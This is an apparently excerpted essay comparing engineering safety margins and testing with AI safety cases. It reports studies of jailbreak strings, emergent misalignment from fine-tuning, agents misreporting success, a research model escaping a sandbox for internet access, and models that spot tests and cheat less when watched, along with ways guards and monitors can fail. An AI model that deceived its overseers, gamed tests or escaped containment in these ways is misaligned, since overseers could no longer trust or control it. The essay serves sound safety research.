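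Margins are also hard to define. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a biology exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing expert teams' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for an earlier model was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed the company's next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that such decisions are based on feel and wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. Without that figure, an assessor cannot tell whether 15 days is close to the limit.

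Anthropic is more specific about automated AI research, and its threshold there involves a doubling of the rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI has already sped up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to three times. If the estimate and the threshold measure the same thing, 1.9 is just below the threshold and three is well above it. The NRC's draft guidance would have operators compare the upper 95% bound with the threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but Mowshowitz disagrees.

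Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for its classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests. For Claude Fable 5.1, it set them to block some harmless requests as well. This is a sensible precaution and resembles over-design. But an engineer can calculate that an over-designed rod will carry twice its load, while blocking more borderline requests doesn't show how much more effort an attacker would need.

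### What the critics would change

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI evaluation lacks theories that connect "something measured to something useful". In their example from ordinary software, the measurement is that a program passed tests designed to exercise every condition in its decisions. The theory behind the test method justifies the useful conclusion that the program contains no unreachable code. For an AI model, the measurement might be that it sabotaged none of 10,000 simulated research projects, but no comparable theory justifies concluding that it will not sabotage a real one.

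They also want assessors to ask how likely a result would be if the opposite conclusion were true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the behavioural tests 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 0.6%. If it can hide its misalignment and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.2%. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is therefore especially important, because if it is wrong, the clean test results provide little evidence for the other claims.

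Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object to using capability scores in place of a risk estimate, because the scores are only inputs to one. Knowing that an AI model could help make a weapon is not enough to estimate how many people would try or how many would succeed. They want developers to map each route from hazard to harm and estimate its likelihood and severity, so that regulators can compare those estimates with limits set in advance.

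Touzet and colleagues also surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic evidence, which rules an event out. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil reactor, which cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That is a stronger argument than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs designs that developers can prove safe. Their survey is a good reason to want deterministic evidence, but it does not show that anyone can build a capable AI model that provides it.

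Two other proposals would change the safety case itself, though neither would supply the missing theory. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) would bring safety cases about alignment back to established assurance methods. For Anthropic, that might mean writing a safety requirement for each of the eight pathways before choosing the tests, and recording which result supports which requirement. Lee and colleagues (2026) would adapt the safety case to systems that keep changing. The two proposals are compatible, because a developer who has linked each claim to its evidence can see which claims to recheck after a change.

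### Relying on the architecture

One reply is that a safety case doesn't need a full theory of every component. Nuclear reactor operators keep the core safe by monitoring a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, rather than measuring everything inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the safe range of such quantities a viability domain, and a guard can keep the system within it. In 2024 they complained that none of the AI safety frameworks they had examined mentioned this approach. OpenAI's layers of barriers and monitors are a step towards it.

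Suppose an AI model recommends settings for a chemical plant, and a simple guard program rejects any setting that would take the temperature or pressure outside proven limits. If several conditions hold, the safety case can rely on the limits and the guard without explaining how the AI model chooses its settings.

Engineers must define the safe range in quantities the guard can measure. They can do this for the chemical plant, but no instrument measures whether medical or legal advice is safe. Restricting who uses an AI model, and for what, reduces the problem. Anthropic, for instance, gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and puts stronger safeguards on the version for general use. A safety case can rely on such a restriction only if the developer enforces it.

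Every relevant action must also pass through the guard, and the guard must act before harm occurs. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That may be soon enough to prevent a chemical reactor from overheating, but a program can send a stolen password in far less time. OpenAI's system also stops the output if the control system becomes unavailable, so this kind of fault leads to a safe state.

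The guard needs stronger evidence than the AI model does. The plant's guard is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. When the guard is also an AI model, as when Claude reviews transcripts, the assessor has to ask the same questions about it as about the first model.

Finally, the assessor cannot assume that the AI model and the guard fail independently, just as they cannot assume this of separately written versions of one program. If the AI model recommends a dangerous setting once in 1,000 requests, and the guard misses all of these settings, one gets through every 1,000 requests, however rarely the guard misses other dangerous settings.

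A capable AI model may also find and exploit gaps in its barriers. An incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to conclude that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitors, which served as a second layer of protection, detected this, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Having other models try to escape is a sensible way to look for such gaps, but only if those models make a full effort.

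## What makes a system predictable beyond its tests

A test directly shows only what happened in that test, whether an AI model was trying to escape a sandbox or a machine was pulling a steel rod apart. Engineers can still infer from one rod how others will behave under untested loads, because matter is regular in ways physicists understand well. Neural networks are regular too, but the regularities researchers have found so far are mostly not the ones a safety case needs.

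### Regularities in matter

The total amount of some quantities, such as energy, stays constant however complicated the process. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 30. Boiling a kilogram of water at atmospheric pressure takes about 2.26 megajoules, so the core can boil away at most about 30/2.26 ≈ 13 kilograms per second. If more water than that reaches the fuel, it will replace what boils away, whatever the layout of the pipes.

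A beam's response to load is monotonic, meaning that more load always produces more sag. If a beam sags 20 mm under 100 kilonewtons (kN) and 22 mm under 110 kN, it must therefore sag between 20 and 22 mm under 105 kN. The response is also continuous, meaning that sag changes without jumps, but continuity alone would allow the sag to rise to 30 mm between those loads and come back down.

Engineers can also ignore most of the detail. A cubic millimetre of steel contains nearly 10²⁰ atoms, but they are so much smaller than the beam that only their average behaviour matters. One measured stiffness is enough to calculate the sag.

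A local change to a structure mostly has local effects. Drilling a round hole in a wide plate under tension can triple the stress at the edge of the hole. One hole radius away from the edge, the stress is only 22% higher than before drilling, and two radii away, it is 7% higher.

Engineers can even use one object to predict another of a different size. Whether the flow in a pipe is smooth or turbulent depends on the Reynolds number,

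Re = ρvd/μ,

where ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed, d the pipe's diameter and μ the fluid's viscosity. For water moving at 1 metre per second in a 10 cm pipe, the number is about 100,000. It is the same at 5 metres per second in a 2 cm pipe, so a laboratory can study the large pipe using the small one. An oil of the same density that is 100 times as viscous would lower the number to 1,000. Pipe flow normally stays smooth below about 2,000, so engineers can predict the change without a test. The method is less reliable when several such numbers matter and a small rig cannot match them all, as with the emergency water in the reactor experiments.

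### Cliff edges that theory can locate

These regularities do not always hold. The steel rod in the first section had a cross-section of 500 square millimetres and could carry 200 kN in tension. Suppose the rod is round and a metre long, with ends that can pivot, and engineers compress it instead of pulling it. At 10, 20 and 30 kN it shortens by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 mm. A straight line through these results predicts 0.5 mm at 50 kN, but the rod will bend sideways and collapse before the load reaches 50 kN.

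Engineers call this buckling, and Leonhard Euler worked out the theory in the eighteenth century. If the rod bows slightly, the load pushes it further out, while its stiffness pushes it back. Both effects grow in proportion to the bow, but only the first also grows with the load. They balance at

P = π²EI/L²,

where E is the stiffness of the steel (200,000 megapascals), L is the length and I measures how well the cross-section resists bending (19,900 mm⁴ here). The result is 39 kN, less than a fifth of the load that the rod could carry in tension.

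The formula is for a perfectly straight rod. Thin-walled cylinders are so sensitive to small dents that some have buckled at less than a third of the load calculated for a perfect cylinder. Engineers reduce the calculated load by a factor based on tests.

Temperature can produce another cliff edge. Warm structural steel stretches before it breaks, but cold steel can snap, and several American cargo ships broke in two this way during the Second World War. As steel cools, the stress needed to make it stretch rises, while the stress needed to split its crystals hardly changes. Below the temperature where the two are equal, the crystals split first. Engineers find this temperature by striking notched specimens at a range of temperatures. Neutrons make steel harder to stretch, which raises the temperature at which it becomes brittle. If a reactor vessel's steel becomes brittle below −20 °C when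 new and radiation raises that threshold by 60 °C, the vessel will be brittle at room temperature. Operators therefore keep specimens of the steel inside the vessel and test some over the years.

In both cases, engineers know which quantities compete and what changes the balance between them, so they know where to look for the point at which the system's behavior changes, even if they need tests to locate it exactly.

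### Parnas's argument about software

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for missile defence. His *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explained why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Traditional engineers mostly work with continuous systems, in which small changes in input cause small changes in output. If they keep the components within their normal operating range, the system cannot behave unexpectedly. Software has a vast number of separate states, and the functions that describe it are not continuous.

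The blog Wordyard (2007) illustrates the point with the volume knob on a radio. If you know how loud the radio is at two settings, you can work out how loud it will be between them. A program that gives the right answer for inputs of 1,000 and 3,000 may still fail at 2,000, because a programmer may have written a separate rule for that number.

Parnas slightly overstates how predictable continuous systems are. The radio example depends on the volume being monotonic as well as continuous, and a small increase in load can have a large effect on a buckling rod. Parnas allows for this by requiring components to stay in their normal range, but engineers have to know where that range ends. They can calculate it for the rod, whereas a program may have no single range within which nearby inputs are safe.

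Computer hardware also has a vast number of states, but Parnas explains that manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits, which they can test exhaustively. Software seldom has this repetition.

### How continuous is a neural network?

The arithmetic inside a typical neural network is continuous, but many networks contain units that replace negative values with zero. Each unit switches between two modes, much like a diode in a circuit. Parnas calls such mixtures hybrid systems, and says engineers can verify one by analysing every combination of modes if there are few enough. A network with 1,000 such units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, although real inputs reach far fewer. Its layers repeat the same kind of arithmetic, but each has its own weights, so engineers learn little about the other layers by testing one.

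Continuity also doesn't limit how steeply the output can change. If each of 30 layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, the whole network could magnify it by a factor of up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. The true figure may be much smaller, but continuity doesn't guarantee that.

A language model's input and output are not even continuous. No instruction is halfway between "delete the file" and "do not delete the file". To produce output, the model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the program running it selects one. If the program always selects the most likely fragment, a drop in that fragment's probability from 50.1% to 49.9% can change the selection, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

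In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image-recognition networks give wrong answers by changing a picture so slightly that people would not notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A simple calculation shows how they can arise. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. Now change every brightness value by 1/255 of the full range, which is the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.015. If an attacker matches every direction to the sign of its weight, the score changes by

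150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9,

nearly 400 times as much. A tester could try a million random changes without seeing anything close to this.

Developers can make networks more robust by training them on altered pictures, but attacks still cause errors. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small pictures, while the best networks were almost perfect on unaltered ones. Language models have a similar weakness, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of apparently meaningless text that made several chatbots comply with harmful requests. Developers have since added filters, which can make attacks harder but don't show that none will succeed.

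### Narrow training with broad effects

Small changes to a network's training can also have unexpected effects. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that had a security weakness and no explanation. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology and to write that AI should enslave humans.

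GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time after the same training. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it, for instance for teaching. The team first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in February 2025, and write that it surprised even researchers in the field.

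Reading the training data may not reveal the danger. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, so an inspector would have seen only ordinary numbers.

The effect is less general than the first results suggested. Betley's team had chosen the eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than versions trained on secure code in both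 runs. Another three did so in only one run.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted early stopping after studying a different model. Even if it works, developers have to find the stopping point by testing, because the last safe point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40. For one model it was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with the other.

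Measurement adds to the uncertainty. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but that the apparent reversal was largely due to a difference in response length.

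### Can researchers predict the damage?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers, before any harmful fine-tuning. The researchers measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closest to that average generally produced the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

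This resembles the stress around a hole, except that distance is measured in the network's activations instead of across the plate. A request for medical advice and a question about ruling the world may seem unrelated to a person but produce similar activations in the network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

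The prediction is still much weaker than an engineer's stress calculation. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer that gave the best correlation. Distance accounts for only about half the variation between those averages, and individual answers vary more. The method ranks prompts by risk but does not show that any prompt is safe. When the researchers paraphrased prompts or added random text, distance alone did not predict the change in harmfulness, although a more detailed measure fitted to each dataset did.

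Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to activation patterns that represent a kind of character. Suppressing these patterns during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Li and colleagues argue against a general change of character as the cause, partly because prompting a model to act evil did not produce the same relationship with distance.

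### Regularities in training

Researchers can predict some other things about networks much more accurately. The best-known example is the loss, the score that training tries to reduce. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text, averaged over many texts. Within a family of similar networks, the loss falls as a power of the computing used:

loss = A × (computing)^(−α).

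If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 11%. Developers can fit the curve to small networks and predict the loss of a larger one before training it. Predicting when a model will gain a particular ability is much harder, as Jesse Hoogland, a learning theory researcher, notes in a talk (2025, in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*).

Some training settings also carry over from small networks to large ones. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. Under a method called μP, developers separate the part of the rate that depends on the network's width from the part that doesn't. Suppose the theory requires a layer's rate to fall in proportion to width, and the best rate is 0.01 at a width of 256. At a width of 8,192, which is 32 times as large, the rate should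 be about 0.0003. Developers can therefore tune the small network and avoid compute-intensive trial and error on the large one, much as the Reynolds number lets engineers use a small pipe to study a large one.

Different networks can also learn similar internal representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. It also reports that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. If the features that matter for safety were similar across networks, tests of one network could count as evidence about another, as tests of sample coupons do for steel made by the same process.

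The evidence so far is mixed. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that apparent similarity depends heavily on how it is measured. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on different kinds of harmful data and compared the directions in which its activations shifted. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the shifts from bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04.

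### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that these regularities are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics, which would explain training as mechanics explains the motion of objects. They are optimistic because researchers know the equations of training and can record every weight and every adjustment. The obstacle is the complexity of billions of weights interacting with each other and with the data.

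The theory can already locate one cliff edge. Suppose a single weight w has its best value at zero, and the loss near there is ½sw², where s is the curvature. The slope is sw, so a training step with learning rate η changes the weight to

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w.

The weight moves closer to zero only if 1 − ηs is between −1 and 1, so a positive curvature s must be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9 and training converges. At 21, the multiplier is −1.1 and each step increases the error. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the curvature often rises to about 2/η and stays there. Simon and colleagues describe work that explains why training such networks usually doesn't diverge.

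This predicts when training becomes unstable as precisely as Euler's formula predicts buckling, but a network can train smoothly and still learn to give dangerous advice.

Hoogland hopes that a related theory, singular learning theory, will help with sudden changes in what a network learns. It approximates training as a competition between solutions, in which the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

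is favoured. Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a complexity of 10, and a complex one has 0.50 and 30. The simple solution wins up to about 20,000 examples, and the complex one wins after that. As with buckling, the switch comes where two competing effects balance. But the formula describes an idealised learner, so researchers have to check whether real networks follow it. They would also need to know which solutions are dangerous. Hoogland warns that two models can behave identically on the training data and differently in use.

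*Quick Paper Review*, an online response to Simon and colleagues, argues that learning mechanics has produced few useful applications apart from rules for transferring settings such as the learning rate, which developers could find by experiment. It also objects that the theory does not try to explain the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it cannot be used to audit that network. A more sympathetic response, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, accepts that researchers know the basic laws of training but finds no satisfying theory of the data that networks learn from.

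Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is needed, and expect that understanding large language models will take a long time. In the meantime, they want theories of smaller pieces of the problem, and expect other research to connect those theories to a model's behaviour. This plan is reasonable for a young science, but an assessor who has to judge a model today cannot count the expected results as evidence.

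### Averages and worst cases

Simon and colleagues say the theory favours accurate predictions of averages over rigorous bounds on the worst case. Suppose an AI model gives a disastrous answer to one request in a million, and its loss on those requests is 10 units higher than usual. Those requests raise the average loss by only 0.00001, so a developer could predict the average almost perfectly without foreseeing the disastrous answers.

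Knowing the average is enough when the harm depends on it. The gas in a boiler presses on the wall through a huge number of molecular impacts, so engineers need the average pressure, not the speed of the fastest molecule. But whether the wall holds may depend on the largest crack in one weld. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* similarly notes that many substances behave like a gas whatever the details of their molecules, while fracture strength can depend sensitively on the particular sample.

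An accurate average error rate may be all a buyer needs for a translation tool whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. But if a single answer could help someone make a weapon, or a single action could shut down a hospital's computers, the assessor also needs a bound on the most harmful behaviour, or at least on how often it will occur.

Attackers make the average even less relevant, because they look for inputs that make the system fail. Parnas raised this problem about missile defence, where the enemy would choose the conditions of the battle and nobody could confidently predict the worst case. In the picture example, knowing the average effect of a random change wouldn't help anyone defend the classifier. The worst change is easy to calculate in that example because the classifier only multiplies and adds. In a network with many layers, the effect of changing one input depends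 on all the others, so the worst change is much harder to calculate.

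## Bounding an AI model's failure rate by sampling

Nobody can yet calculate the worst thing a large network will do, but developers can sample its outputs and count the harmful ones. Materials engineers similarly break test specimens to set a design allowable, instead of calculating the strength of steel from its atoms. The equivalent for an AI model would be an upper limit on its failure rate at a stated confidence level.

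### From coupons to prompts

The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the failure precisely enough for two reviewers to agree on it, and decide whether to count answers, conversations or complete tasks.
2. Define the population of inputs, such as all conversations on one product in March.
3. Fix the version of the AI model and its settings, including its standing instructions, tools and filters. Then draw inputs at random from the population and run them.
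4. Judge every output.
5. Calculate a tolerance bound, which here is an upper limit on the share of inputs that lead to a failure.
6. State the version, settings and population that the bound covers.

Whether failures are counted per action or per task matters most for agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a task of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of causing harm. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real tasks as well as their mix.

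The sample also has to exclude the prompts developers used to adjust the filter, just as a simulation has to be tested on data that wasn't used to calibrate it. The procedure in *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) therefore freezes the system before measuring its failure rate on separate data.

The closest published example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took random ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model judged the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team checked their predictions by applying the same judge to real conversations with the new model. The study excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results do not cover those uses.

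By the zero-failure formula, 10,000 sampled prompts without a failure bound the rate at 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That sounds much stricter than an A-basis strength, which lets 1% of the material be weaker. But designers also keep a margin, so weak metal does not usually break, whereas a harmful answer is already a failure. Popular AI models also answer so many queries that a low rate can still mean many failures:

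| Prompts sampled without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures allowed per day at a billion queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Sampling works well for common failures but can easily miss rare ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. If the sessions were independent and the judgements correct, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1.7% to 2.3%. At a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 100 times a day, but a sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

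### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Sampling many answers to each prompt can reveal rarer failures. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may produce a harmful answer on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next fragment of text. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

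In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's chance of producing the harmful output its elicitation probability. They forecast this probability for the riskiest prompt in a large deployment, using a regularity from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If p is the elicitation probability that only the riskiest 1/n of prompts reach or exceed, then −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

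Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts and find that the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. This tenfold step, from 1% to 0.1%, shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds. At that rate, two more tenfold steps shrink it to 4 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.78. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the riskiest one should produce the harmful output about 1.7% of the time, although the testers may never have seen that output.

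Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers calculated how likely each of several Anthropic models was to answer with a particular sentence. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts.

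This is much better than reporting that no failure occurred, but it is not yet a tolerance bound. The forecast depends on ten prompts and has no stated uncertainty, though Jones and colleagues list estimating it as future work. It also covers only one particular sentence out of many possible harmful answers. In a smaller test on whole answers, they correctly predicted three times in four whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

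Measuring elicitation probabilities from whole answers takes a lot of computing, which Angell and colleagues reduce with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for how much more likely each answer has become. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely as it was under the original model. The original model's rate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. On five small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

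The same study shows how sensitive these probabilities are to wording. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer about once in 5,000 tries. When asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it did so 45% of the time. This was the highest rate among 25 rewordings, none of them designed as an attack. The researchers could still forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, but they had split the rewordings at random into test and deployment sets. Both sets could therefore contain versions of the same request, which makes the forecast easier than one for a new kind of request.

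### Estimating rare outputs from inside the network

Some failures may be so rare that testers never find a prompt that causes them, but it may still be possible to estimate their probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates this with a hash function, a program that scrambles its input into an apparently random number. Finding an input that produces a chosen 256-bit number is practically impossible, but it is easy to work out that a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it.

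They tested the idea on language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a particular fragment of text the model's top prediction. They picked fragments with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured by running each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

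Two of the methods searched for inputs that made the fragment more likely, then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced, as in importance sampling. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the activations just before the output and split each set into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,000 real sets into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the fragment. The search methods were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, and both beat simple sampling.

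*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found serious problems with both approaches on the same models. For the rarest fragments, the searches often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous error. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates before comparing them, using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate the probabilities, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

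Their own method breaks a rare event into more common stages. If one set of activations in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The estimates were less biased overall than the older method's but varied more from fragment to fragment. Some were far too low because the method relies on an approximate distribution of activations, so the older method's overestimates might be preferable for a safety case.

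The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The paper's method calculates a network's average output from its weights without running samples. It is more efficient than sampling, but only for wide networks whose weights are still random. These methods have not yet produced a bound for a full-size chatbot, whose harmful outputs are also much harder to define than a single fragment of text.

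### When users or the AI model change

The population of inputs is less stable than a factory's material because users choose the inputs and their choices change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than it changed when the next model replaced that one. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

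Their predictions were still useful. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was better mainly where the rate had changed by at least half, and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such cases.

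The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while appearing to search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Even if the prediction had come from only 100,000 conversations, its upper 95% bound would have been about 6 per 100,000. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have reduced.

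Attackers cause a bigger problem. Suppose that one prompt in 10 million makes an AI model give dangerous instructions, and ordinary users trigger 100 such failures a day. If someone finds one of these prompts and 10,000 people use it in a day, the number of failures that day rises about a hundredfold, even though the model has not changed. The original bound was correct for the population that the testers sampled, but the prompts now come from a different one. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts either, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

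An updated AI model is like a batch made by a changed process. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an interviewing agent whose conversations became better structured after an update in April, while its rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. An average quality score would have hidden this increase. Changes to instructions, tools or filters can matter as much as new weights, so the developer has to retest after those too.

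A quick acceptance test is less informative for an AI model than for a metal. Engineers can measure the strength of five metal coupons and detect a drop before anything fails in service, whereas checking five of a model's answers shows only whether each one passed. If an update raises the model's failure rate to 1 in 1,000, a check of 500 prompts has a 39% chance of including a failure, and developers need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance.

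### When the AI model recognises a test

Unlike steel coupons, AI models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and tests in *EvalDetectBench*. Both teams score a model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score in 2025 was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks. In the 2026 study, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three US companies scored highest in its family. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the US level in a few months.

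Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference. GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

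Models can also do worse in safety tests than in similar real situations, as all six models did in Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect explanations shifted the results in opposite directions.

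*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it describes as tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. A tester who measured 7% and applied it to real use could underestimate the cheating rate by a factor of about five, and more runs under the same conditions would not correct the error.

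To correct for this, developers need to know how much test awareness changes the failure rate. Anthropic's investigators found that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little indication of whether test awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs mentioned being tested so often.

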